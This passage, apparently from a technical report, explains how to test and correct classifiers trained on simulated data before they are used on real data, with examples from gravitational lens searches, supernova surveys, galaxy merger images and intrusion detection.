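Equal flag rates on simulated and real data don't prove that the classifier is equally precise on both. The invented classifier from the first section flagged 125 of 1,000 test items, 80 of them correctly. If 1,000 real items included half as many positives and a new kind of harmless item that often scored high, it might flag 40 positives and 85 negatives. The total would still be 125, but precision would fall from 64 to 32 per cent. Lipton and colleagues prove that equal flag rates do imply equal prevalence if label shift is the only possible difference and the classifier is better than random.

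Comparing all the scores uses more information than comparing flag rates at one threshold. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Lipton and colleagues applied it to a classifier's outputs on images of handwritten digits, after removing half of the fives from one of the data sets. It detected the change more often than a standard test on the images, and training the classifier for longer improved detection. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared methods on several data sets with many artificial shifts, and a statistical test on the outputs of a pretrained classifier performed best. Drift alarms in live systems repeat this kind of comparison over time.

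### Training a second classifier to tell simulated from real

Comparing scores reveals only the differences that affect the scores. A classifier two-sample test looks for differences in the items themselves. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps, which for simulated data are:

1. Take equal numbers of simulated and real items, and label each one by its origin. The class of interest, such as "has an Earth-like planet", plays no part.
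2. Shuffle the items and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a second classifier to predict an item's origin.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate how likely an accuracy at least this high would be if both samples came from the same distribution.

If the two distributions are the same, the second classifier does no better than chance, and its accuracy on *n* test items has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*). With 1,000 test items, that is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6 per cent is significant at the 5 per cent level. Small differences take more test items to detect. If the second classifier's true accuracy is 53 per cent, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives about a 60 per cent chance of detecting the difference with 1,000 test items and about a 98 per cent chance with 4,000. Training the second classifier on more items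 would improve it but leave fewer for the test.

Real and simulated samples often differ in size, which makes accuracy hard to interpret because always guessing the larger group would beat 50 per cent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) instead uses the AUROC, which doesn't require equal proportions. Competitors in data science contests also train classifiers to tell two datasets apart. They call this "adversarial validation" and use it to find features that differ between the training data and the data used to score the leaderboard.

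A significant result does not mean that the difference is large. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing the accuracy with a p-value, the probability calculated in step 5. The accuracy is more useful as a measure of how far apart the distributions are. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relates it to the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of items. If *a* is the best accuracy that any classifier could reach, this distance equals 2*a* − 1. An actual classifier may be less accurate than that, so using its accuracy in the formula gives a lower limit on the distance.

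Lu and colleagues compared real road tests of self-driving cars running the same software version. A classifier distinguished different weeks in the same region with 53.3 per cent accuracy and different regions in the same week with 66.5 per cent accuracy, which correspond to distances of about 0.07 and 0.33. In two artificial examples, accuracies of 53.1 and 64.9 per cent both gave a p-value of 0.012, the lowest their estimation procedure could produce.

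An accuracy near 100 per cent means that the two samples have little or no overlap, but the reason may be trivial. If all the simulated images are in one file format and all the real ones in another, the second classifier can separate them by compression traces, however realistic the simulated galaxies are. It may also be able to recognise machine-written text by common opening phrases. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) adds that small differences in every dimension add up, so the accuracy can be surprisingly high for data with many dimensions.

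Developers can remove the obvious artefacts and run the test again. They can also restrict it to features the first classifier uses. For the planet forest, these would be the architecture and the innermost detectable planet's mass and period. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at which items the second classifier gets right with the most confidence and which features it relies on. Lu and colleagues searched for groups of similar driving scenes in which one week was over-represented, and found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks. A person can then judge whether such a difference matters for the task. Rabanser and colleagues found such classifiers helpful for judging whether a shift is harmful.

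An accuracy near 50 per cent can also be misleading, especially when positives are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of items are positive in both samples, and that the simulated negatives are indistinguishable from real ones but the simulated positives look nothing like real ones. Recall on simulated data is then useless for predicting recall on real data. But the total variation distance between the simulated and real data is only 0.01, so even the best possible second classifier would tell them apart with an accuracy of only 50.5 per cent. A developer would need a test set of about 62,000 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference from 50 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level.

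### Estimating the real prevalence

If label shift is the only difference between simulated and real data, the flag rate on real data is enough to estimate the real prevalence. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *π*, the share of flagged items is

flag rate = *rπ* + *f*(1 − *π*).

Solving for the prevalence gives

*π* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

For example, the invented classifier has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. If it flags 8 per cent of real items, the estimated prevalence is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4 per cent. At that prevalence, 1,000 items would contain 40 positives, of which it would flag 32, and 960 negatives, of which it would flag 48. The total of 80 flags matches the 8 per cent rate, and 32 of them would be correct, giving a precision of 40 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on the simulated test set.

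Lipton and colleagues call the general method black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the classifier's outputs. With more than two classes, the single equation becomes a system of linear equations, and solving it means inverting the confusion matrix. After submitting their paper, they learned that epidemiologists had worked on an earlier form of the estimator in 1966. The method has three conditions:

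- Label shift is the only difference between the two data sets.
- Every class that occurs in the real data also occurs in the simulated data.
- The confusion matrix is invertible. With two classes, this means that *r* and *f* differ.

The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but a poor one makes the estimate very uncertain, because any error in the flag rate is divided by *r* − *f*. The planet forest for stars of 0.5 solar masses has a recall of 98 per cent and a false positive rate of 95 per cent at a simple majority of votes. An error of one percentage point in its flag rate would change the estimated prevalence by about 35 points.

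Prevalence is hard to estimate when positives are very rare, even with a good classifier. At its strictest threshold, the solar-mass forest wrongly flagged 18 of 1,029 systems, so its false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If a content classifier had the same error rates and one message in 10,000 were harmful, that uncertainty alone would produce an error of about 0.5 points in the estimated prevalence, or 50 times the true value.

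Applying the formula to the three planet forests at the 90 per cent threshold gives strange results. Davoult and colleagues don't report these estimates, which follow from their counts:

| Stellar mass (Sun = 1) | Recall | False positive rate | Share of real systems on the final list | Estimated real prevalence | Simulated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 1.7% | 0.7% | −1.3% | 75% |
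| 0.5 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 5.6% | 46% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 12.0% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 75% | 14% |

Prevalence can't be negative, but sampling error can produce a negative estimate when the true value is near zero, and −1.3 per cent is about two standard errors below zero. If the forest had flagged 14 solar-mass systems before the team removed binaries, the estimate would be −0.5 per cent, well within the sampling error. The estimate of 75 per cent for the smallest stars has a standard error of roughly 24 points. These estimates therefore don't strictly rule out label shift. But accepting them would mean believing that the Bern model is badly wrong about how common Earth-like planets are, and in opposite directions for different stars, while correctly modelling what systems with and without such planets look like. The model's known errors in the number and position of planets make that hard to believe.

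Lipton and colleagues propose a more direct check on the label shift assumption. The developer weights the simulated items so that the classes have their estimated real shares, then tests whether the weighted items match the real ones. A mismatch too large to be due to chance means label shift can't be the whole explanation. But a match doesn't confirm label shift, since covariate shift could have produced the same inputs.

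### Reweighting the simulated test set

A developer who assumes covariate shift instead can correct for it with importance weighting. Under this assumption, the simulated labels remain valid and only the mix of items is wrong. Each simulated item therefore gets a weight

*w(x)* = *p*_real(*x*) / *p*_sim(*x*),

which is how many times more common such items are in real data. The estimated precision on real data is the total weight of the true positives divided by the total weight of all flagged items.

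Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of bright objects and 70 per cent of faint ones. If 80 per cent of the simulated objects are bright, its accuracy on them is 90 per cent. If only 20 per cent of real objects are bright, matching the real proportions means giving each bright simulated object a weight of 0.25 and each faint one a weight of 4, and the estimated accuracy falls to 75 per cent. The faint objects are only a fifth of the test set but carry four-fifths of the weight, so the estimate is less reliable than the size of the test set suggests.

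With many features, the two densities are unknown, but the second classifier from the two-sample test can estimate their ratio. If it was trained on equal numbers of simulated and real items and gives an item a probability *d* of being real, the item's weight is *d* / (1 − *d*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. This works only if *d* is close to the true probability, and Lipton and colleagues object that the usual way of estimating such weights has no proof of correctness.

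Lu and colleagues used a cruder version, applying weights only to groups of driving scenes whose frequency had changed. They used one week of road tests to estimate how often uncomfortable driving would occur in two later weeks, and the estimates were within 1 per cent of the measured values. This was an easy case because both data sets were real and came from similar conditions. Their method makes no correction when the two-sample test finds a large shift.

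Importance weighting fails when real items have no simulated counterpart. For example, the Bern model produces no binary stars, so no weights can make its output represent them. Davoult and colleagues were therefore right to remove binaries from their list. Wherever *p*_sim is zero and *p*_real is not, the weight is undefined and the simulated test set can't be used to estimate the classifier's errors there.

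*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) assumes that the labelling rule is the same for synthetic and real data. If the synthetic data also cover everything that occurs in the real data, and no real item is more than a fixed number of times rarer in the synthetic data, then the bound on the error on real data shrinks with the number of training examples at the same rate as for real training data, up to a constant factor.

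Without full coverage, there is no such guarantee. Odunlami and colleagues consider a classifier that follows the best possible rule wherever synthetic data occur and the opposite rule everywhere else. It does as well as possible on any synthetic test but as badly as possible on real items that the synthetic data don't cover. A flexible enough family of models contains a close approximation to this classifier, and even unlimited synthetic data can't distinguish it from a good one. A guarantee is still possible if the classifier's score and the true odds can change only slowly between similar items. The extra error on real data is then at most the probability that a real item lies too far from every synthetic item on which the classifier follows the best rule.

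To see whether this happens with realistic data, the team took 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears and had a vision-language model describe each one. Four image generators then produced 32,200 synthetic counterparts from these descriptions. A classifier trained to tell real from synthetic images was almost perfectly accurate, even though many of the synthetic images looked photorealistic. The team then trained networks on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. This produced a classifier that misclassified at most 0.5 per cent of synthetic images but 99.25 per cent of real ones.

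Odunlami and colleagues stress that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. They also trained 90 different network architectures on synthetic images alone, and those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. For one generator, synthetic error accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in real error. Synthetic test results may therefore help in choosing between classifiers of this kind. Estimating the error rate on real images also requires some labelled real images, to find out how it is related to the synthetic error rate.

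The team takes the near-perfect separation as evidence that real and synthetic images hardly overlap. It could also come from traces left by the generators that have nothing to do with the animals. Both could be true, which would help explain why ordinary classifiers perform better than the worst case. A two-sample test can show that the worst case is possible, but not how close a particular classifier is to it.

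### Testing for a drop in accuracy

Other methods use the classifier's confidence to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled data. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses such an estimate to test whether accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen margin. It computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each item, such as the probability of the top answer and the gap between the top two answers. A simple statistical model, fitted on labelled data from the original source, converts these signals into a probability that the answer is correct. The average of these probabilities over a data set is the estimated accuracy.

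The filter compares this estimate between the original test data and a new user's data. It returns "suitable" only if there is strong enough evidence that the classifier is sufficiently accurate for the new data. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", which can mean either that accuracy has dropped or that the sample is too small.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on land-use images, cell images and online comments. Accuracy had dropped by more than 3 percentage points in about 8,400 of the nearly 29,000 trials on land-use images, and the filter never returned "suitable" in any of them. The trials recombined 46 sets of user data and three trained models, so they are much less independent than the same number of separate experiments would be. The comments are the closest of the three to content screening, but they came from the same distribution as the original test data, so they didn't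 test how the filter handles a real shift in text.

The filter is designed for covariate shift and doesn't address label shift. It guarantees a limit on how often it wrongly judges a classifier suitable, but only if the estimated probabilities are accurate on the new data or the size of their error is known. A classifier trained on simulated data may be confidently wrong about real items, and the unlabelled data may not reveal this.

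Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend regularly collecting a small labelled sample from the user and adjusting the margin. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 5 points too high on the test data and 12 points too high on the user's data. The estimated drop is then 7 points smaller than the true drop, so to allow a true drop of 10 points, the developer would have to set the margin at 3 points.

The published tests also measure accuracy, which stays high when positives are rare, even if the classifier misses all of them. A filter for content screening would need to estimate errors separately for flagged and unflagged messages, and Pouget and colleagues did not test one that does.

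### When the labels change but the inputs don't

These methods all use unlabelled real items and labelled simulated items. If two sets of real data contain the same items but differ in which ones count as positive, every check gives the same result for both. The checks can therefore miss concept shift entirely. This shift can arise as soon as a classifier goes into use, if the people who wrote the labelling rules for the simulated data and the people who judge real cases disagree about what counts as positive.

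Suppose the invented classifier that flags 80 of 1,000 real items is screening messages. By the developer's definition, 32 of the flagged messages are harmful, so precision is 40 per cent. If the platform's reviewers use a narrower definition and consider only 16 of them harmful, precision is 20 per cent. The flag rate is 8 per cent and the estimated prevalence is 4 per cent under both definitions, so a reviewer has to read and label some of the messages to discover the disagreement.

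## How well do simulation-trained classifiers do on labelled real data?

Several research teams have tested simulation-trained classifiers on real items whose class they knew from other evidence, such as a spectrum or an expert's inspection. In some tests the classifier did nearly as well as on simulated data, but in others it did worse than a program that gives every item the same answer.

### Simulated and real gravitational lenses

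Euclid, a European space telescope, is surveying about a third of the sky, and its images are forecast to contain around 170,000 detectable gravitational lenses. Astronomers knew of only a few thousand candidates beforehand, so the networks that search for lenses have mostly been trained on simulated ones. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1). From simulations to sky*, Lines, Collett and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on simulations reduces performance on real images.

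They started with Zoobot, a network already trained to recognise galaxy shapes using about 100 million classifications by volunteers. They then took 14,794 simulated lenses and about 5,000 real images of other galaxies, kept a fifth of each for testing, and trained Zoobot further on the rest. Each simulated lens was a real Euclid image of a galaxy with computed arcs of light added, so most of the picture was real.

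The real lenses came from a search of Euclid's first week of data. Five networks scored 1.09 million galaxies, and volunteers inspected about 115,000 of them, including 40,000 picked at random. Experts graded the roughly 7,000 most promising and gave 497 of them one of the top two grades. Lines and colleagues built the real test set from 110 of these lenses and 30,000 of the randomly picked non-lenses. They rescaled precision to match the survey's ratio of about 2,200 non-lenses per lens.

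The table also gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The last column is for a second version of the network, also trained on real lenses and more real non-lenses.

| | Trained on simulated lenses, tested on simulated | Trained on simulated lenses, tested on real | Trained on simulated and real lenses, tested on real |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
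| Best F1 | 0.993 | 0.374 | 0.651 |
| Precision at 50% recall | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Precision at 90% recall | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Although the first version had an AUROC of 0.941, people using it would have to look at about 32 images for each lens to find 90 per cent of the real lenses.

The precision of 1.00 in the first column is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated test set had only about 1,000 non-lenses, and although the network flagged none of them, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 2,200 non-lenses per lens, that rate would reduce the precision to about 0.12, so the fall from 1.00 to 0.24 does not by itself show that the network did worse on real images. The false positive rates do show this, because the precision on real data at 90 per cent recall implies a rate of about 1.3 per cent, at least four times the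 rate on the simulated test.

Lines and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which all ten lens-finding methods did significantly better on simulated images than on real ones. They also cite a team that simulated lenses in two ways in 2017. Networks trained on one kind excelled at finding that kind and did worse on the other. A developer with two independent simulations can therefore train on one and test on the other to see, before any real labels exist, whether a classifier may do worse on real data.

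### Two supernova surveys

Cosmologists use Type Ia supernovae to measure distances and would like to identify them from their light curves alone, because spectra are scarce. Pasquet, Pasquet and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network, PELICAN, on 219,362 light curves simulated to resemble those of the Sloan Digital Sky Survey (SDSS). They tested it on 582 real SDSS supernovae with known spectra, of which 500 were Type Ia and 82 came from the collapse of massive stars.

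The network's accuracy on the real data was 0.462, whereas calling every supernova a Type Ia would have given 0.859. It classified 269 supernovae correctly, so it found at most 54 per cent of the Type Ia supernovae. The AUROC was 0.722, so its scores partly separated Type Ia supernovae from the others, but the threshold was badly wrong for real data. The same design had reached an accuracy of 0.942 on simulated light curves for a different survey, after training on only 2,000 examples. Pasquet and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the simulated curves, whose sampling and noise were ideal.

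A similar experiment five years later had much better results. In *The Dark Energy Survey 5-year photometrically classified type Ia supernovae*, Möller, Wiseman and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier called SuperNNova on 3.6 million simulated supernovae, half of them Type Ia. They tested it on 30 simulated runs of the survey, in which each type of supernova appeared at its expected frequency. Recall was 98.4 per cent and precision was 97.3 per cent.

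The real survey produced 13,118 candidates with good enough light curves, and astronomers used spectra to confirm 400 of these as Type Ia supernovae. SuperNNova scored 368 of the 400 above the threshold of 0.5, a recall of 92 per cent. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall of 6 points. The classifier misclassified 14 of the 400 (3.5 per cent) with high confidence, giving them scores below 0.001. Recall for the whole survey could be even lower, because supernovae bright enough for a spectrum tend to have cleaner light curves.

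Möller and colleagues relied on the simulation to estimate precision. They put contamination at around 6 per cent among the 3,547 candidates above the threshold, and at under 1 per cent among the 2,298 that passed further cuts on the shape and colour of the light curve. As a partial check, none of the 83 candidates identified from their spectra as core-collapse supernovae was in the final sample.

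This agrees with the simulation but can't confirm a contamination below 1 per cent, because finding none out of 83 is compatible with up to 3.6 per cent of such supernovae getting through. The simulation predicts that the survey detected about 3,470 supernovae other than normal Type Ia. If 3.6 per cent of them got through, that would be about 125 supernovae, or 5 per cent of the final sample. The final sample's size was also close to the simulated prediction of 2,360 ± 43, but missed supernovae and contaminants could partly cancel out in the total.

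Both teams generated their training data with SNANA, a widely used package for simulating supernova surveys. They used different networks, training set sizes, surveys and models of the rarer supernova types, so it's unclear which of these explains the difference in their results.

### When the labels differ

A test on real data can also mislead if the real labels and the simulation define "positive" differently. Pearson, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Galaxy Mergers in Observations and Simulations with Deep Learning*, trained one network on images from EAGLE, a simulation of how galaxies form, and another on real SDSS images. Both had to recognise galaxies that were merging or had recently merged.

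In EAGLE, a merger is an event on record: two galaxies at one time step have become one at the next. For the network they studied most closely, the team used mergers within 100 million years of that event. The SDSS mergers were 3,003 systems that volunteers had picked out by eye and astronomers had checked again, so they are mostly the obvious ones. The classes were of equal size in both data sets. The simulation-trained network did as follows:

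| | Simulated images | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Recall | 0.632 | 0.467 |
| False positive rate | 0.328 | 0.175 |
| Precision | 0.658 | 0.727 |
| AUROC | 0.787 | 0.658 |

The two accuracies are almost equal only because the network flagged far fewer real images of either class as mergers, and the resulting falls in recall and false positive rate happened to cancel. AUROC also fell, which means the network was worse at ranking mergers above other galaxies in the real images.

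In the opposite direction, the network trained on SDSS images had an accuracy of 0.915 on other SDSS images but only 0.530 on simulated ones, where its AUROC was 0.502, no better than guessing. Pearson and colleagues checked the simulated mergers that their simulation-trained network had missed and found that most simulated mergers were less conspicuous than those in the SDSS catalogue. Part of the gap is therefore a concept shift, because the catalogue's definition of a merger leaves out those that nobody can see.

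The Euclid test has a milder version of this problem. Simulated lenses counted however faint their arcs were, while experts had to recognise a real lens for it to count. Lines and colleagues also left out 585 doubtful candidates that the experts had given a lower grade, which probably made the real test easier. The way the real lenses were found probably did too, because experts were unlikely to see a lens that all five networks had ranked low. A later search of the same data, which relied less on simulations, found 95 more candidates with one of the top two grades.

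### Making the simulation more realistic

One obvious repair is to add the telescope's blur and noise to the simulated images. Pearson and colleagues did this in four steps. They blurred each EAGLE image as the SDSS telescope would, placed it in a real SDSS image to give it real noise, reduced its resolution, and dimmed it to match a realistic distance. They also trained and tested networks on partly processed images:

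| Processing of the simulated images | Accuracy on simulated images |
|---|---|
| None | 0.876 |
| Resolution only | 0.821 |
| Dimming only | 0.823 |
| Noise, resolution and dimming | 0.679 |
| All four steps | 0.652 |

Blur or noise alone changed the accuracy by about one percentage point at most. Together, the processing steps removed most of the network's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5. A developer who had tested only on clean images would have expected an accuracy of 0.876 on real images, but the network trained on fully processed images reached 0.646 on them. These figures show how much of the original accuracy depended on unrealistically clean images. Measuring how much the processing helped on real images would require also running the network trained on clean images on SDSS data.

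Selection also affects accuracy, because training sets with reliable labels contain mostly bright supernovae. Pasquet and colleagues measured this effect with simulated data from the 2010 Supernova Photometric Classification Challenge. PELICAN had an accuracy of 0.856 when trained on 1,103 examples selected as a real telescope would select them, and 0.911 when trained on 1,103 chosen at random. The accuracy of boosted decision trees, an older method, rose from 0.705 to 0.843. Because the number of examples was the same, the differences of 6 and 14 points come from the selection. A simulation can include faint supernovae in the right proportion if its developers know how the survey selects objects. Möller and colleagues applied the Dark Energy Survey's detection and selection rules to their simulated supernovae before training.

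The Euclid simulations had real backgrounds and the right blur, but the gap was still large, so the remaining difference was probably in the lenses themselves. Lines and colleagues investigated this by mapping the network's internal representations of the images in two dimensions, with similar representations close together. The real lenses fell between the simulated lenses and the non-lenses. Many simulated lenses had bright, complete rings, while the real ones more often had faint, partial arcs, so the simulated lenses were too easy to identify, as in Space Warps. The simulations also used mostly large red galaxies as lenses, whereas 30 to 40 of the real ones were disc galaxies.

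Another approach is to build the simulated data from observations. *MALLORN* (2025) describes artificial light curves for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new survey telescope. The developers converted real flares from the centres of galaxies, recorded by the Zwicky Transient Facility, into the light curves Rubin would record. They used real flares because classifiers trained on theoretical models may perform poorly in use. However, such a data set can include only the kinds of object that the Zwicky survey could detect.

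### Adding real examples to the training data

Adding a small number of real examples to the training data can help a great deal. When Pasquet and colleagues added 80 real SDSS light curves to PELICAN's 219,362 simulated ones, accuracy rose from 0.462 to 0.868 and AUROC rose from 0.722 to 0.850. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the network had learned to tell the types apart, because calling everything a Type Ia already gives an accuracy of 0.859.

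For Euclid, Lines and colleagues added to the training set the 387 real lenses that were not in the test set, each in four orientations, and about 100,000 real non-lenses. Precision on real data rose from 0.24 to 0.84 at 50 per cent recall, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 at 90 per cent recall, so the hardest lenses were still about as hard to find. The team projects that astronomers would find 25 to 30 per cent more lenses in future Euclid data for the same amount of visual inspection.

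Adding real lenses raised the projected number of discoveries by about 20 per cent, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for real non-lenses. The smaller gain from non-lenses makes sense, as the original non-lenses were already real images. About half of the improvement came from the first fifth of the added data, which contained fewer than 80 real lenses.

The simulated lenses were still useful. Training on the original set and real data together gave an F1 of 0.651, compared with 0.512 for real data alone and 0.374 for the original set alone. Lines and colleagues expect this to change when there are as many real lenses as simulated ones. They also warn of a feedback loop. Networks found many of the real lenses, so a network trained on them may miss the same kinds of lenses that earlier networks missed, and carry that bias into the next search. Inspecting randomly chosen galaxies is one way to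 find lenses that the networks miss.

Mixing can also do harm. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained classifiers to recognise attacks in records of network connections, which include details such as duration and the number of bytes sent. Investigators often can't train on the original records for legal or privacy reasons, so the researchers fitted a generative model to real records and used it to generate artificial ones. Unlike the astronomers' simulations, this method needs real data from the start.

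They tested every classifier on real traffic from three public data sets. The scores here are macro F1, the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for harmless connections:

| Data set | Number of features | Trained on real | Trained on synthetic | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | 78 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 45 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Kitsune | 7 | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

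The paper's main result is the first row, where synthetic training lowered the score by only 0.01. Synthetic training failed on the other two data sets. The Kitsune classifier had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.22, so it flagged nearly everything. Vela and Pellicer conclude that the method works best with at least 30 numeric features, but UNSW-NB15 has 45 and its score still fell to 0.52. Three data sets are too few to establish such a threshold.

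Comparing the real and synthetic features would not have predicted these failures. The researchers measured the gap between real and synthetic values of each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The average gap was 0.38 for CICIDS2017, 0.41 for UNSW-NB15 and 0.34 for Kitsune. Kitsune's synthetic data was therefore the most realistic by this measure, but it produced the worst classifier. One possible reason is that the statistic is calculated separately for each feature, so it does not measure how features combine.

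On CICIDS2017, training on a mix of real and synthetic data gave worse results than training on either alone. Vela and Pellicer attribute this to the share of harmless connections, which was about 78 per cent in the mixed training set and 60 per cent in the synthetic one. The higher share could bias the classifier towards calling connections harmless, but confirming this would require a second run with matched proportions. On the other two data sets, mixing brought the score back up to the level of real data alone, but no higher. The real records evidently accounted for that score, with no measurable contribution from the synthetic ones.

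### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation methods try to make a network ignore whatever separates simulated items from real ones. Many of them need no labels for the real items. Lines and colleagues describe a common type, the domain-adversarial neural network, as a possible next step for lens searches. It has three parts:

- Shared layers turn each item into a set of features.
- A label predictor uses the features to decide whether the item is positive. It learns from the simulated items, which have labels.
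- A domain classifier uses the same features to guess whether the item is simulated or real.

Training adjusts the domain classifier to guess well and the shared layers to make it guess badly. If *L*_label and *L*_domain measure the errors of the two classifiers, the shared layers are trained to minimise

*L*_label − *λL*_domain,

in which the number *λ* sets how much weight the second aim gets. In practice, a "gradient reversal layer" flips the sign of the domain classifier's corrections before they reach the shared layers. Ideally, the network keeps features such as the curve of an arc and drops features such as an artificial noise pattern.

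The method can fail when prevalence differs between the simulated and real data. Suppose that half of the simulated images contain a lens, compared with one in 2,200 real ones. If the shared layers gave the features exactly the same distribution in both sets, the label predictor would flag the same share of each. A predictor that was right about every simulated image would then flag half of the million or so galaxies in the Euclid search, which contains only about 500 lenses. Developers can reduce this problem by weighting the simulated classes to match the real prevalence, if they have a good estimate of it.

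Reported gains from adaptation vary. Adapting the J-PAS classifier of stars, galaxies and quasars to the real survey removed about two-fifths of its errors. PELICAN's first stage learns to compress and reconstruct unlabelled light curves from the test data to reduce the mismatch, but its accuracy with simulated labels alone was still 0.462, and it needed the 80 labelled examples to improve.

### Why each repair needs a fresh test set

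Retraining changes a classifier's scores, so the old version's recall and false positive rate no longer apply. The new version needs its own test on real items that were not used in the repair.

When training mixes simulated and real data, the real training examples have to be kept out of the test set. The PELICAN study's results table lists the same 582 supernovae as the test set before and after the 80 real light curves were added to training. If the 80 were among the 582 and the network classified all of them correctly, its accuracy on the other 502 was 0.847, slightly below the accuracy of labelling everything Type Ia. Copies and near-copies also have to stay on the same side of the split. Pearson and colleagues made six images of each simulated galaxy from different angles and treated them as separate galaxies, so views of the same galaxy could end up in both the training set and the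 test set.

When developers make a simulation more realistic, they often use a labelled real sample to decide which noise model or mix of objects to keep. The classifier's score on that sample is then likely to be too high, even though no real item entered the training set. The same applies when they use the sample to choose *λ* in domain adaptation. Methods that learn from unlabelled real items also need a test on items they haven't seen, since the network may have adapted to one season's data and do worse on the next.

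Lines and colleagues set their 110 test lenses aside before adding real data to the training set, so their main comparison is sound. But they also used these lenses to compare many training mixtures, and they report the best F1 over all thresholds, which amounts to choosing the threshold on the test data. When they repeated the test with four other groups of real lenses, the results varied more between groups than between training runs, and the original group was harder than average.

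The improved network's precision is also harder to measure because so few false positives remain. A precision of 0.84 at 50 per cent recall corresponds to between one and two false positives among the 30,000 test non-lenses. With one, the precision would be 0.87, and with two it would be 0.77. Other developers of Euclid lens finders now use the same test set, which makes their results comparable but increases the risk that they will tune their methods to its 110 lenses. Euclid's next data release should solve this, as the team expects it to contain 10,000 to 15,000 lenses.

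### The first Rubin alerts

Data from the Rubin Observatory will test many simulation-trained classifiers. Astronomers expect the observatory to send out about 10 million alerts a night, each reporting a change in the sky, and services called brokers classify them. To prepare the brokers, organisers of the ELAsTiCC project sent about 50 million simulated alerts to seven of them between September 2022 and January 2023, according to *Opportunities in AI/ML for the Rubin LSST Dark Energy Science Collaboration* (2026). The exercise tested whether the brokers could handle the stream and gave developers simulated data for training and testing their classifiers.

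*Early Identification of Optical Tidal Disruption Events* (2025) describes a classifier for the flares that occur when a black hole tears a star apart. Its developers expect to train the Rubin version on simulated ELAsTiCC data at first, then retrain it on real flares once Rubin has found enough of them.

Rubin's own software includes a network that separates real changes in the sky from image artefacts. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) explains that the observatory's staff first trained it on simulated images with artificial points of light added at random places. The paper warns that the test results will not be representative for variable stars, comets and other variable objects, because the added points don't imitate all the ways real objects vary.

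By mid-2026, brokers were classifying real alerts. *A Pilot Study to Verify the RR Lyrae Candidates* (2026) lists the classes that two brokers, ALeRCE and Lasair, assigned to 40 candidates with at least 50 detections each. RR Lyrae stars brighten and fade regularly. ALeRCE used an early version of a classifier that sorts alerts into five classes, including variable stars, supernovae and artefacts, based on small images. Lasair compared each alert's position with existing catalogues. Agreement between the two would not prove that either is right. If astronomers confirm the candidates independently, the share of confirmed stars that a broker labelled as variable stars will measure its recall for RR Lyrae stars. Measuring precision would also require a sample of the other objects that the broker labels as variable stars.

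## How should a labelled real sample be drawn, and how large must it be?

A labelled sample gives reliable estimates if each item's chance of selection is known. Existing labels rarely meet this condition because they were collected for another purpose. Astronomers, for example, take spectra of the objects that interest them, and moderators read the posts that a filter has flagged. Estimates from such samples can be wrong even if every label is correct.

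### Why convenient labels mislead

Sevilla-Noarbe and colleagues tested their star-galaxy classifiers against two kinds of label. Hubble images show nearly every object in a patch of sky, whereas spectra exist only for objects that someone chose to observe. The team warns that spectroscopic surveys give some kinds of source priority and that other kinds are hard to identify from a spectrum, so purity and completeness measured on them can be strongly biased. It therefore used only spectroscopic catalogues with a relatively even selection. Even so, the AUROC depended on the labels:

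| Source of the labels | CLASS_STAR | SPREAD_MODEL | CM_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble images, COSMOS field | 0.898 | 0.954 | 0.957 |
| Hubble images, supernova fields | 0.885 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Spectra, supernova fields | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| Spectra, Stripe 82 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.972 |

CLASS_STAR is the network trained on simulated images, and the other two classifiers measure how extended an object looks. CLASS_STAR is clearly the worst of the three when judged against Hubble images, but the best when judged against spectra from Stripe 82, a well-studied strip of sky. The Stripe 82 data are shallower, so they lack the faint objects on which the classifiers differ most. Quasars may also explain part of the reversal, because the two kinds of label treat them differently. A developer with only the Stripe 82 labels could easily have picked the wrong classifier for a deep survey.

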